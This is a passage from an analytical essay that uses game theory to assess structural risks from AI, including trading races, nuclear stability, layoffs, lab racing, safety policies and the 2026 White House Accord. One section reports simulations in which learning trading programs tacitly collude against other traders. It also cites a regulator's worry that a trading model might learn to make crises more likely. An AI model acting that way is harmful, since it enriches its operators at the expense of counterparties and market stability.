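The main objection to Budish and colleagues' account is that computers seem to have made trading cheaper. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began publishing prices automatically, starting with a few shares and adding others over several months. Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld used this staggered introduction in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011) and found that the change increased trading by algorithms and narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, especially for large companies. Kirilenko and colleagues also write in their 2014 draft that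 automation greatly reduced the cost of acting as an intermediary.

Both claims can be true because they make different comparisons. Hendershott and colleagues compare automated trading with what came before, and Aquilina and colleagues compare it with automated trading under another rule. Investors may pay less than they did in 2002, and ending the races could still cut what they now pay to trade with market makers by 17 percent. A ban on fast trading could reverse any savings since 2002, whereas batching orders keeps automated trading and removes most of the reward for being a millionth of a second faster.

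There are better reasons to doubt that batching would work as well in practice as in the model. A market maker often buys on one exchange and sells on another at the same moment, and might charge more for the risk if it had to wait for an auction on one of them. The model is also little help in predicting how traders would behave if one exchange adopted batching while its competitors kept trading continuously.

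### Trading programs that learn

The race and the crash involve programs that follow fixed rules. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) instead simulates traders that learn by Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the pricing studies. These traders have private information about an asset's true value.

Such traders face a dilemma of their own. Suppose two of them know that a share is worth $12 more than its price, and every thousand shares they buy raises the price they both pay by $1. If each buys 3,000, the price rises by $6 and each makes $18,000. If each buys 4,000, it rises by $8 and each makes $16,000. If one buys 4,000 and the other 3,000, the first makes $20,000 and the second $15,000. Each trader makes more by buying 4,000, whichever amount the other buys, but both would make more if they each bought 3,000.

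Dou and colleagues found that these programs, like the pricing programs, often learn restraint without communicating and earn more than the competitive profit. In the example, restraint raises the traders' joint profit from $32,000 to $36,000 at the expense of those who sell to them, and the price moves only halfway to the true value instead of two thirds of the way.

They found two mechanisms. In some markets, the programs learn to trade aggressively for a while after a price movement that suggests another program has stopped trading cautiously. This works only if prices aren't too noisy for a program to detect such movements. In noisier markets, the programs become cautious because of an error in learning. Large trades are more exposed to bad luck, so a program may lose money on its first few, rank them low and stop trying them, which means it never corrects the ranking. Two programs with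 the same learning method tend to make the same error, and both profit from it.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to calling behaviour "collusion" when it involves no agreement or intent. That is a fair point about the word, and perhaps about the law, but the other traders lose the same amount whatever we call it. A more serious limit of the Wharton paper is that its markets and traders are simulated. Firms that use AI to trade may choose other methods, and a person watching the results might notice that larger trades would earn more.

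Regulators also worry about shared errors. In *Financial Stability in Focus*, published in April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models or data might take similar positions and all sell at once in a crisis. It also considered whether a trading model could learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. No person would want that harm, but the program would be working towards it. Whether the risk counted as structural would depend on whether we treat the program as a player or as a faulty tool.

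Similar behaviour is dangerous when trading programs all sell together, but not when they all stop together. Berman thought the trouble in 2010 came partly from firms pausing at different times and for different reasons, and compared the market to a stadium where half the crowd is standing and half is sitting. After the crash, the SEC approved a trial rule that paused trading in a share everywhere once its price moved by 10 percent within five minutes.

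### From simple programs to AI

The program that sold 75,000 contracts in 2010 followed one rule about volume. It didn't learn or predict anything, and few people would now call it AI. The crash is therefore weak evidence about how capable AI systems would behave, but it shows how quickly programs can interact to produce an outcome that none of their owners chose. The SEC's staff needed three months to assemble the stock market data for an event that lasted minutes. More capable programs might recognise an absurd price and buy, which would have helped in 2010, or they might react to each other in ways that are even harder to reconstruct.

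The speed race depends even less on intelligence. Any technology that let one firm react slightly sooner than another would have created the same dilemma under the same rule. The race therefore supports the claim that automation can trap competitors, but no claim about AI in particular. The condition that AI caused the change in payoffs holds only if AI includes every automated trading program.

Two differences limit the comparison with a race between AI labs. First, a trading firm that moves too fast usually loses money it can earn back, and the E-mini recovered within the hour. Second, every E-mini trader has to use the same exchange, which can pause trading for five seconds or change how it matches orders. Rival labs can develop AI without going through a shared institution, so someone would first have to create one with that kind of power and persuade or compel the labs to accept it.

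## Harms that the definition leaves out

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples of structural risk include nuclear forces that AI makes vulnerable, monopoly, the loss of jobs and privacy, and Uber's fatal crash in 2018. Some of these don't meet all four conditions of the formal definition: nobody wants the harm, the outcome is a Nash equilibrium, it is Pareto-inferior, and AI caused the change in payoffs.

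### Nuclear forces that a rival can find

Nuclear deterrence depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped states find each other's submarines and mobile missile launchers, each could hope to destroy most of the other's weapons by striking first. In the table, peace is worth 0 and being struck while waiting is worth −100. If both states strike, each is equally likely to have struck first, so each gets the average of the payoffs for striking alone and for being struck while waiting.

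| A state's payoff when | Secure forces | Vulnerable forces |
|---|---|---|
| both wait | 0 | 0 |
| it alone strikes | −90 | −20 |
| it alone waits | −100 | −100 |
| both strike | −95 | −60 |

Both columns are stag hunts, but they differ in how likely a state must think an attack is before striking becomes its better choice. The threshold is 95 percent with secure forces and one third with vulnerable forces. Daniel Ellsberg called this threshold the "critical risk" in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), a paper for RAND.

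This example can meet all four conditions. Neither state wants a war, both striking is an equilibrium, and both would prefer a payoff of 0 to −60. If each state thought there was a 40 percent chance that the other would attack, both would have waited if their forces had been secure, so AI caused the war even though war was already an equilibrium.

Mutual fear can also escalate, as Schelling (1958) explained in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) quotes his example of a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other is afraid of him.

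Ellsberg wanted the United States to raise the Soviet Union's critical risk by putting missiles in submarines, hardened silos or mobile launchers, where a first strike would destroy fewer of them. Unprotected missiles at fixed sites in Europe would have lowered it, because they would have been easy to destroy but dangerous if the United States fired first. The Soviet Union would therefore have had more reason to attack on a doubtful warning.

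*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* treats the ability to strike back as the main difference between a nuclear standoff and a race to AGI. Fear of retaliation protects a state that waits in a standoff, but a state that waits in the race may lose everything to the winner. The standoff would be more like the race if a first strike could destroy a state's ability to retaliate.

It is uncertain whether AI will have this effect. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that sensors, AI analysis and precise conventional weapons may together put mobile launchers and submarines at risk. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said submarines would still be hard to find, because seawater blocks radar and submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. An attacker would need to find them all at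 once, because a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads. But a state that wrongly believes its forces are vulnerable may still strike, so the danger also depends on what states believe AI can do.

### Harms from which someone gains

If AI favours large companies, one of them may take over a market. Its customers pay more and its competitors close, but its owners gain, so the monopoly is not Pareto-inferior to competition. Companies might be in a trap while they compete to become the monopolist, if each spends more on the contest than its chance of winning is worth. But customers would pay the higher prices whether or not the companies had been in a trap.

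Job losses usually don't meet the same condition because employers save money by replacing workers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes an exception in which workers are also the companies' customers. Suppose an industry has five companies that pay each worker 100, and AI can do a worker's job for 60. A laid-off worker recovers a quarter of the lost income elsewhere, and workers spend 80 percent of their income on the industry's products. Each lost job therefore saves one company 40 but costs the industry 60 in sales.

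The company that replaced the worker saves 40 and bears only a fifth of the lost sales, or 12, so it gains 28. But if all five companies do the same, each saves 40 and loses 60. The owners and the workers are all worse off, although automating was each company's dominant strategy. A universal basic income would not change this strategy, because a company would receive the extra sales whether or not it automated. A tax of 48 on each automated job, equal to the loss that falls on the other four companies, would make all five keep their workers.

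Companies can fall into the trap even when some automation is profitable for all of them. In one of the paper's examples, where each further task is harder to automate, seven companies automate 65 percent of tasks, although 35 percent would give them the highest profits. A monopolist would choose the most profitable level because it would bear the whole loss of sales when displaced workers spend less. If displaced workers found better-paid jobs, companies would automate too little, since most of the extra sales would go to each company's rivals.

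The result depends heavily on how much workers spend on their own industry's products. If the share in the first example were 10 percent instead of 80, each lost job would reduce sales by only 7.5, and all five companies would gain by automating together. Few industries sell most of their output to their own workers, so the trap is more plausible for the economy as a whole. But the owners' spending then matters too, and the basic model assumes they buy none of the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that allowing for such spending doesn't eliminate the problem.

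Whether the definition covers a loss of privacy depends on who bears it. Suppose an app gives each of its thousand users a benefit worth 5 for sharing their data, but each person's data helps AI predict things about all the users, which harms each of them by 0.01. Sharing is best for each user whatever the others do, but when everyone shares, each gains 5 and loses 10. This is a commons problem, which the definition covers. If the data instead revealed things only about people who don't use the app, the users would gain while other people lost, and the definition would leave that harm out.

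The company that runs the app also gains from the data. If it counts as a player, universal sharing is Pareto-inferior only if the users could pay the company to stop collecting. The users lose 5,000 in total, so such a payment could leave everyone better off if the data is worth less than that to the company.

### Pressure inside one company

Uber's car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but the engineers had switched the brake off. A game that treats Uber as a single player leaves out the relationship between those engineers and the new chief executive they wanted to impress.

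The chief executive and the engineers could have been in a trap of their own. If the chief executive rewards a smooth ride and can't easily judge safety, the engineers may remove the brake even though both sides would prefer a safer car that sometimes stops abruptly. A promise not to punish abrupt stops would help both sides, if the engineers believed it. Even then, the case would not meet the condition about cause, because the pressure came from the possible closure of the engineers' division rather than from AI. The chief executive might also have accepted the danger. A comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* objects to calling the crash simply an accident, on the grounds that the engineers decided to put looking good above safety.

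### The avalanche criterion

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's comparison with an avalanche suggests another definition, under which a risk is structural if changing one agent's behaviour would leave the risk much the same. Clarke and Whittlestone add that when many people could set off an avalanche, preventing one means stopping all of them.

Suppose two fast labs each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. The total risk is 19 percent, and it falls to 10 percent if one lab becomes careful. If a hundred equally dangerous developers create the same total risk, it falls only to 18.8 percent when one of them becomes careful. In both cases, being fast can be the dominant strategy even though everyone may wish that all were careful, but only the larger group meets the avalanche criterion.

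Two players can also meet it if the dangers they create overlap. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon's model of a race between two countries, one fast country creates as much danger as two, so if both are fast and one slows down, the danger stays the same.

A harm can also meet the avalanche criterion without being a trap. If economies of scale favour a monopoly and one company declines to become the monopolist, another probably will. But the monopolist's owners still gain, so the formal definition excludes the case.

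The avalanche criterion is vague because its result depends on which agent changes its behaviour, and how. In the table of nuclear payoffs, if both states are about to strike and one decides to wait, there is still a nuclear war. If the same state had hidden its missiles better a year earlier, its rival might never have considered striking. A government is also a single agent, and it could make all hundred developers careful at once by passing a law.

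The avalanche criterion helps a campaigner decide whether to spend time persuading one lab to slow down. With two labs, success would nearly halve the risk, although the lab that slowed down would be worse off. The payoffs are a better guide to whether the labs would support a rule that applied to both.

### What the models assume away

The models mostly treat a company or a state as a single decision-maker, but real leaders also have rivals at home. From 1958, China and India pushed troops into border regions that both claimed, which led to a war in 1962 that neither side wanted. Baliga and Sjöström cite explanations based on domestic politics. Mao was struggling with the consequences of collective farming, and Nehru's critics attacked his friendly policy towards China after China's repression in Tibet.

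A modeller can reply with a more detailed game. In Baliga and Sjöström's game, looking tough at home reduces what a leader loses by challenging another state. The game also includes military strength, the losses from war and the advantage of moving first. A less obvious result is that greater losses from war can make war more likely, because each side expects the other to give way.

The extra detail makes the conclusions depend on more things that are hard to measure. In the main version, the game resembles a stag hunt if war would do little damage and moving first is a big advantage, and otherwise resembles chicken. But if states fear a surprise attack rather than a seizure of territory, the game can also resemble a stag hunt when war would be very damaging. The results are also harder to interpret, because once Nehru's popularity counts towards India's payoff, an outcome that both governments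 prefer may be worse for both populations.

Pareto comparisons also assume that people's preferences stay the same. Kilian describes a widespread belief that social media recommendation algorithms gradually change what people want, often towards more extreme content. Suppose someone who wanted to watch videos for half an hour a day comes to want three hours. Three hours is better by their new preferences and worse by their old ones.

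A modeller can let earlier choices affect later payoffs, or treat the same person at an earlier and a later time as two players. Such a model might predict how the person will change, but the modeller still has to decide which preferences count. That is an ethical judgement, which the original definition seemed to avoid by taking people's preferences as given.

Another assumption is that players know their options and one another's payoffs. When they don't, the usual model is a game of *incomplete information*, in which players assign probabilities to what they don't know. *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2009) uses one to describe Schelling's reciprocal fear. Each state knows what it would gain or lose by attacking a peaceful rival, but doesn't know what its rival would gain or lose by doing the same.

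Suppose the figures are spread evenly between −1.6 and 0.4, and a state that is attacked loses 1 less if it attacks too. The 20 percent of states with a positive figure attack in any case. Since there is now a 20 percent chance of being attacked, states with figures between −0.2 and 0 attack in self-defence, which raises the share to 30 percent. The higher risk leads more states to attack, and the share rises until it reaches 40 percent, twice what it would be if no state attacked out of fear.

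This is also the only equilibrium, whereas the stag hunt has two. But that depends on how widely the figures vary. If they lie between −0.9 and −0.1, everyone attacking and nobody attacking are both equilibria again. The modeller therefore has to know the range of possible hostility and assume that the states know it too. The modeller also can't assign a probability to an option that nobody has imagined, and Winter-Levy acknowledged that AI might invent ways of finding submarines that people can't anticipate.

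Finally, the rules of the two-lab game are fixed, but powerful players can change the rules in practice. Kilian warns that governments in a hurry to adopt AI may come to depend on a few companies. A modeller can add an earlier stage in which the players compete over the rules. Suppose a law would make both labs careful, so that each gets 3 instead of 2, but would cost a chip maker 1 in lost sales. The labs would together spend up to 2 on lobbying for the law, and the chip maker would spend up to 1 on blocking it. The labs should win if all lobbying is equally effective. But if the government's reliance on the chip maker makes the chip maker's lobbying three times as effective, the law fails.

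The result now depends on how lobbying works, and the model has to take the rules of lobbying as fixed. The set of available outcomes also becomes less clear. If the chip maker can always block the law, an analyst might say that the labs cannot both be careful. The race would then no longer be Pareto-inferior, although it would be just as dangerous.

### Risk as a property of a complex system

In the 2025 revision of *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, Kilian uses research on complex systems, in which many parts affect one another and small changes can have large effects. This account doesn't require an equilibrium or a fixed set of players. It divides structural risks into three overlapping groups:

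- Existing structures can make AI more dangerous, as when a norm of sharing software leads developers to release models before anyone knows what they can do.
- AI can change society, for example by making it easier for people with little expertise to design chemical weapons.
- Feedback loops can make an initial problem worse.

In Kilian's example of a feedback loop, China's policy of removing barriers between civilian research and its armed forces increased American distrust, and the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China. The restrictions led to a black market and sped up the development of China's own chip industry. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues more generally that intervening in a complex system changes the system itself. In the two-lab game, by contrast, a fine lowers the payoffs for being fast and changes nothing else.

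Some harms of this kind involve few choices once they begin. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which AI controls the water supply that cools the data centres AI depends on. A single failure could then spread through both systems. Game theory might help explain why people had connected the systems, but it would add little to an engineer's explanation of how the failure spread.

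Incentives are only one of Kilian's three main drivers of structural risk, alongside trust and power. All three operate at every level, from individuals to the whole world. On this view, monopoly and the loss of privacy count as structural risks because they change who has power over whom, even if somebody gains.

Including so much makes the account less precise. Kilian's diagram shows the connections as arrows marked plus or minus, but not how strong each effect is. Suppose distrust leads to an arms build-up, which causes more distrust. The diagram would look the same whether distrust levelled off or kept growing. The total would level off at twice the initial increase if each round added half as much distrust as the one before, but it would grow without limit if each round added 10 percent more than the one before.

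Kilian acknowledges that sorting structural risks is a "chicken-and-egg problem" and that measuring them is difficult and imprecise at best. Kilian proposes an index that would score how fast AI is spreading, how far companies and armed forces have adopted it, how well policy is keeping up, and how much people depend on it. Experts would have to turn some of the evidence, such as press reports, into numbers. Whoever combined the scores would also have to decide how much good policy offsets greater dependence.

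Kilian suggests using the index to set up simulations in which companies, states and individuals interact thousands of times. Whoever wrote the rules for how each of them behaves would have to decide, as a game theorist does, what a company wants, what it knows and whether to treat it as a single mind.

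## Whether the models make testable claims

If a modeller can decide what a company wants, the model may fit whatever the company does. If two labs race, the modeller can set T, the payoff for racing while the other lab slows down, at 4 and call the race a prisoner's dilemma. If both labs slow down instead, the modeller can set T at 2.5 and call their restraint a stag hunt. A critic could fairly object that neither model predicted anything, because the modeller chose T after seeing what the labs did.

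The critic could add that a stag hunt has two equilibria, so it fits both a race and a slowdown even if the payoffs never change. And claiming that AI *caused* a race means comparing our world with one without AI, which nobody can observe.

### What a fitted model rules out

Payoffs that fit one observation also imply predictions about others. With the payoffs after AI, a fine of more than 2 for being fast should end the race. If both labs kept racing under a fine of 2.5, that would show the payoffs were wrong.

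Gan assumed that three competing labs each use half their computing power for research and fitted the model to that figure, so the model's agreement with it is not evidence for the model. But with the same settings, the model predicts that each lab would use only 11 percent for research if there were two labs, and 95 percent if there were four.

Gan's model may also fail to fit if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent. The labs would then go faster than half speed even with no prize for coming first, so no level of competition would make them stop at half speed. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the danger are 5 to 10 percent, but argues that the model needs a higher figure because it assumes development at full speed. Anyone who thinks the danger is 10 percent even at full speed has to reject either the model or the assumption about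 research.

Fitting values is still a poor substitute for measuring them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a gap between what AI can do and people's capacity to control it, but calls the gap conceptual shorthand because neither side has an agreed scale. T and R are also shorthand until someone says how to measure them. Their commercial part could be measured, at least roughly, by comparing what companies earned from products they released before a rival's with what they earned from products they released after it.

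The stag hunt is harder to test, but some events would count against it, such as a lab staying careful for years while its rival is fast. The stag hunt also implies that a temporary rule can have a lasting effect. Suppose a government makes both labs careful for a year and then lifts the rule. With the payoffs from before AI, both should stay careful if each has come to expect it of the other. With the payoffs after AI, both should go back to racing, unless each fears that the other would retaliate in later years.

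Researchers can sometimes estimate what would have happened without AI by comparing places that adopted a technology with places that did not, as Assad and colleagues did with German petrol stations. The leading labs have no such comparison group. Researchers could instead check whether a lab tests a product for less time when a rival is close to releasing a similar one. That would show whether competition shortens testing, but not whether AI created the competition.

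### Where the predictions conflict

The models disagree about three changes that we might be able to observe.

| Change | More speed or danger | Less speed or danger | Assumption behind the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| More developers | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues; Gan; Armstrong and colleagues, if nobody knows any team's capability | Polborn; Armstrong and colleagues, if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot | How much of the harm it causes each developer bears |
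| Rivals' capabilities become visible | Armstrong and colleagues, compared with nobody knowing anything; Tan, near the end of the race | Fudenberg and Koh; Tan, while the race is far from over | Whether a developer can respond before the race is over |
| Perceived danger rises | Tan, if each state trusts its own AI more than its rival's | Fudenberg and Koh | Whether a developer expects its rival to go ahead anyway |

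In Polborn's model, a reckless player suffers the full catastrophe no matter how many rivals it has. In Gan's main version, each lab accounts for a smaller part of the industry's danger as more labs enter, so each has less reason to slow down. Gan also tries a version in which the danger from each lab stays fixed. There, a lab in an industry of five chooses the same research share as a lab in an industry of two, although the industry of five is more dangerous overall.

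A new competitor at the frontier would therefore be a useful test if we could see how each existing lab responded. Measuring the industry's total danger would be less useful, because that total rises in both of Gan's versions.

Gan's model shows why "perceived danger" is too vague to use in a test. If every stage of development became more dangerous, each month of delay would prevent more harm and the labs would slow down. But if safety research were a quarter less productive than Gan assumes, the chance of catastrophe at the original speed would rise from 75 to 86 percent, yet the labs would speed up, raising their research share from 50 to 95 percent, because a month of delay would add less safety. Alarming news about AI could therefore have opposite effects, depending on whether it concerns the models or the attempts to make them safe.

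### Offering a limit that binds everyone

One test for a trap that doesn't require measuring the payoffs directly is whether a lab would accept an enforceable and verifiable limit that applies to both labs. A trapped lab should accept, because it would rather both labs were careful. In the two-lab game after AI, where the limit would raise its payoff from 2 to 3, it should accept even if complying lowered that payoff by almost 1. Labs that profit from racing at the public's expense should refuse.

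A refusal wouldn't prove that a lab likes the race, though, because the lab might doubt that the limit would hold. It would get 0 if its rival cheated, so the limit is worth accepting only if the lab thinks it is more than two thirds likely to hold. A lab that puts the chance at 60 percent expects 1.8 from the limit and 2 from the race.

The lab might also fear a developer outside the agreement. Suppose a foreign company would take half of each lab's payoff if both labs were careful, but nothing if both were fast. The limit would then be worth 1.5 to each lab, and both would refuse it, but they would accept a limit that also bound the foreign company.

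Further offers could help distinguish between these explanations. If a lab refuses because it distrusts the inspectors, stricter inspections should change its mind. If it fears an outsider, it should accept a limit that lapses when the outsider speeds up. A lab that still refuses probably has different payoffs or is holding out for better terms. For example, a lagging lab might reject a freeze at current capabilities, which would suit the leader, and accept only a limit that let it catch up.

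Firms' acceptance of a limit also needs careful interpretation. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect established firms and their profits. Such firms might welcome a limit because it kept newcomers out, just as the two shops would welcome a law against Sunday trading. Their acceptance would then show that the race is bad for them, but not that it is dangerous. A limit that let careful newcomers enter would be a better test.

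Labs should accept the offer in both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, so their acceptance also wouldn't show which game they are in. One could test this by offering inspections without penalties, which would end a race only in the stag hunt.

The executives who called for pacing in September 2026 were not responding to an offer of this kind, so we know only that they say they would accept one. President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI and cybersecurity is a smaller case. It encourages developers to give the government and some critical infrastructure operators access to advanced models 30 days before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). A delay for everyone would leave the order of the race unchanged, so labs that wanted to slow down together should not have minded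 the longer period. The shorter period would be evidence about their payoffs only if we knew who had asked for it and why.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Two leading developers have put their rivals' behaviour into their own safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in the version of April 2025, covers the case where another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower its own safeguards against that type of danger, but only if it

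- judges that doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. Its conditions do prevent a race to the bottom between two companies that both have it, because each would have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other's. But a third company with no such rule could lead both to weaken their safeguards, and the more danger it had already created, the easier it would be to argue that weaker safeguards at the other two added little risk.

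Anthropic's policy changed more. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) cites a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do whatever others do from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it won't promise to follow alone. It also makes three promises that depend on competitors, the first two of which concern "highly capable" models, roughly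 those that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has or is about to have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or close to one, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
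| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

Promising to match careful competitors is how a lab should play a stag hunt if it trusts the others. With the payoffs after AI, a lab that kept the promise would get 3 when it could have had 4. The promise is therefore some evidence that Anthropic's R is higher than its T. But the evidence is weak, because a single competitor without a strong argument would release Anthropic from the promise, so Anthropic may never have to make the sacrifice.

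Competition may not be the whole reason for the change. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears has "not yet arisen", and says that fixed lists of safeguards for future models had proved too rigid. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, suggests that the company may already have been releasing models whenever it found its own arguments reasonable. If so, dropping the old promise changed little, because it hadn't constrained the company much.

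Anthropic's explanation implies a testable prediction. If other developers' carelessness keeps Anthropic from tightening its safeguards, Anthropic should tighten them once those developers become careful. If they did and Anthropic didn't follow, the collective action problem would look more like an excuse.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (which December reports list as SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to set up controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and to have an internal team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord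 is voluntary and has no penalties, though it acknowledges that these steps might later become law.

Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies agreed in December on a set of dates. By 31 December each is to form its team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards in place and aims to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

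Gan's model predicts that the Accord won't slow development, because each lab still gains as much as before from getting ahead, so the Accord provides a test of the model. It isn't the kind of limit that would show whether the labs are in a trap, though, because it has no provisions on speed and nobody can enforce it.

If development continues as fast as before, that will only weakly support Gan, because anyone who thinks voluntary promises are empty would predict the same. Gan's model also makes a less obvious prediction. If audits led each lab to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 10 percent, the labs would also raise the share used for research from 50 to 59 percent. If the safety share rose to 25 percent, the research share would reach 75 percent. The labs would take the extra computing power from their customers, and their faster pace would undo part of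 the gain in safety.

To check this, someone would need to know how each company split its computing power between research, safety and customers for some time before and after the Accord. The prediction would fail if research shrank as safety grew, for instance because the companies couldn't afford to serve fewer customers. Gan's model leaves out current revenue, so this is a real possibility.

Without those figures, outsiders could still compare how fast the six companies and other developers reach similar levels of capability. If the signatories slowed down relative to the others after September 2026, that would count against Gan's forecast, unless something else, such as a chip shortage, had slowed them. Audits might also slow the signatories in a way the model doesn't include. If every signatory waited for its auditor before each release, they would all lose about the same amount of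 time, so none would fall behind the other signatories.

### Whether safety testing has shrunk

The race models predict that competition reduces precautions, and testing is one of the easier precautions to count. Some changes in the developers' policies fit that prediction. In October 2024 Anthropic began to let six months' worth of improvements accumulate after a model's initial training, up from three, before requiring another comprehensive assessment. In April 2025 OpenAI made automated tests the standard check for every model its framework covered and reserved slower expert investigations for cases that needed more evidence.

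Anthropic said that testing every three months had forced its staff to test often rather than thoroughly. OpenAI said that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, so its tests had to keep up. Neither company cited competition, but rivalry might still be part of the explanation, since a company that feared no rival could release models less often.

Other changes point the opposite way. Anthropic now publishes reports on the overall risk from its models and has outside experts review them. It will withhold from these reviews only what the law or its legal rights require, and the reviewers may publish their disagreements. The Accord would also add auditors.

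All of this concerns what companies say they will do, not how much testing they did. A better study would record how many days testers had with each model, and whether they had fewer just after a rival released a better one. Even that could mislead, because automated tests may find more in an hour than people find in a week. Researchers could also plant known faults in models and measure what share each company's tests caught. If that share fell whenever a rival caught up, that would support the race models much better than the current evidence does.

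### What 272 experts expect

Expert opinion is easier to collect. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what others wrote.

One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", a race among developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. Its average severity was 3.49 out of 5, tied with AI's dangerous capabilities for the highest on the list. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6 percent chance (95 percent confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6 percent) of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by late 2030 if governments and companies took no new measures. With practical measures, the estimate fell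 to between 5 and 10 percent.

These figures don't test the game theory. Saeri and colleagues describe them as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. Those beliefs may also come partly from the models. The Anh Han, who built several of the race models, co-authored the study, and many of its co-authors took part as experts. Stephen Cave, who warned in 2018 about talk of an AI race, also took part. If experts think races are dangerous because they have read so, their agreement adds no new evidence.

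Waiting until 2030 won't do much to test a 16.6 percent forecast, which is compatible with a catastrophe and with none. If a catastrophe happened, people would still argue about whether competition had caused it. Experts could instead forecast the effects of a particular change, such as how many days the leading labs would spend testing their next models if another company caught up with them. If a company did catch up, researchers could compare those forecasts and the game models' predictions with what the labs did.
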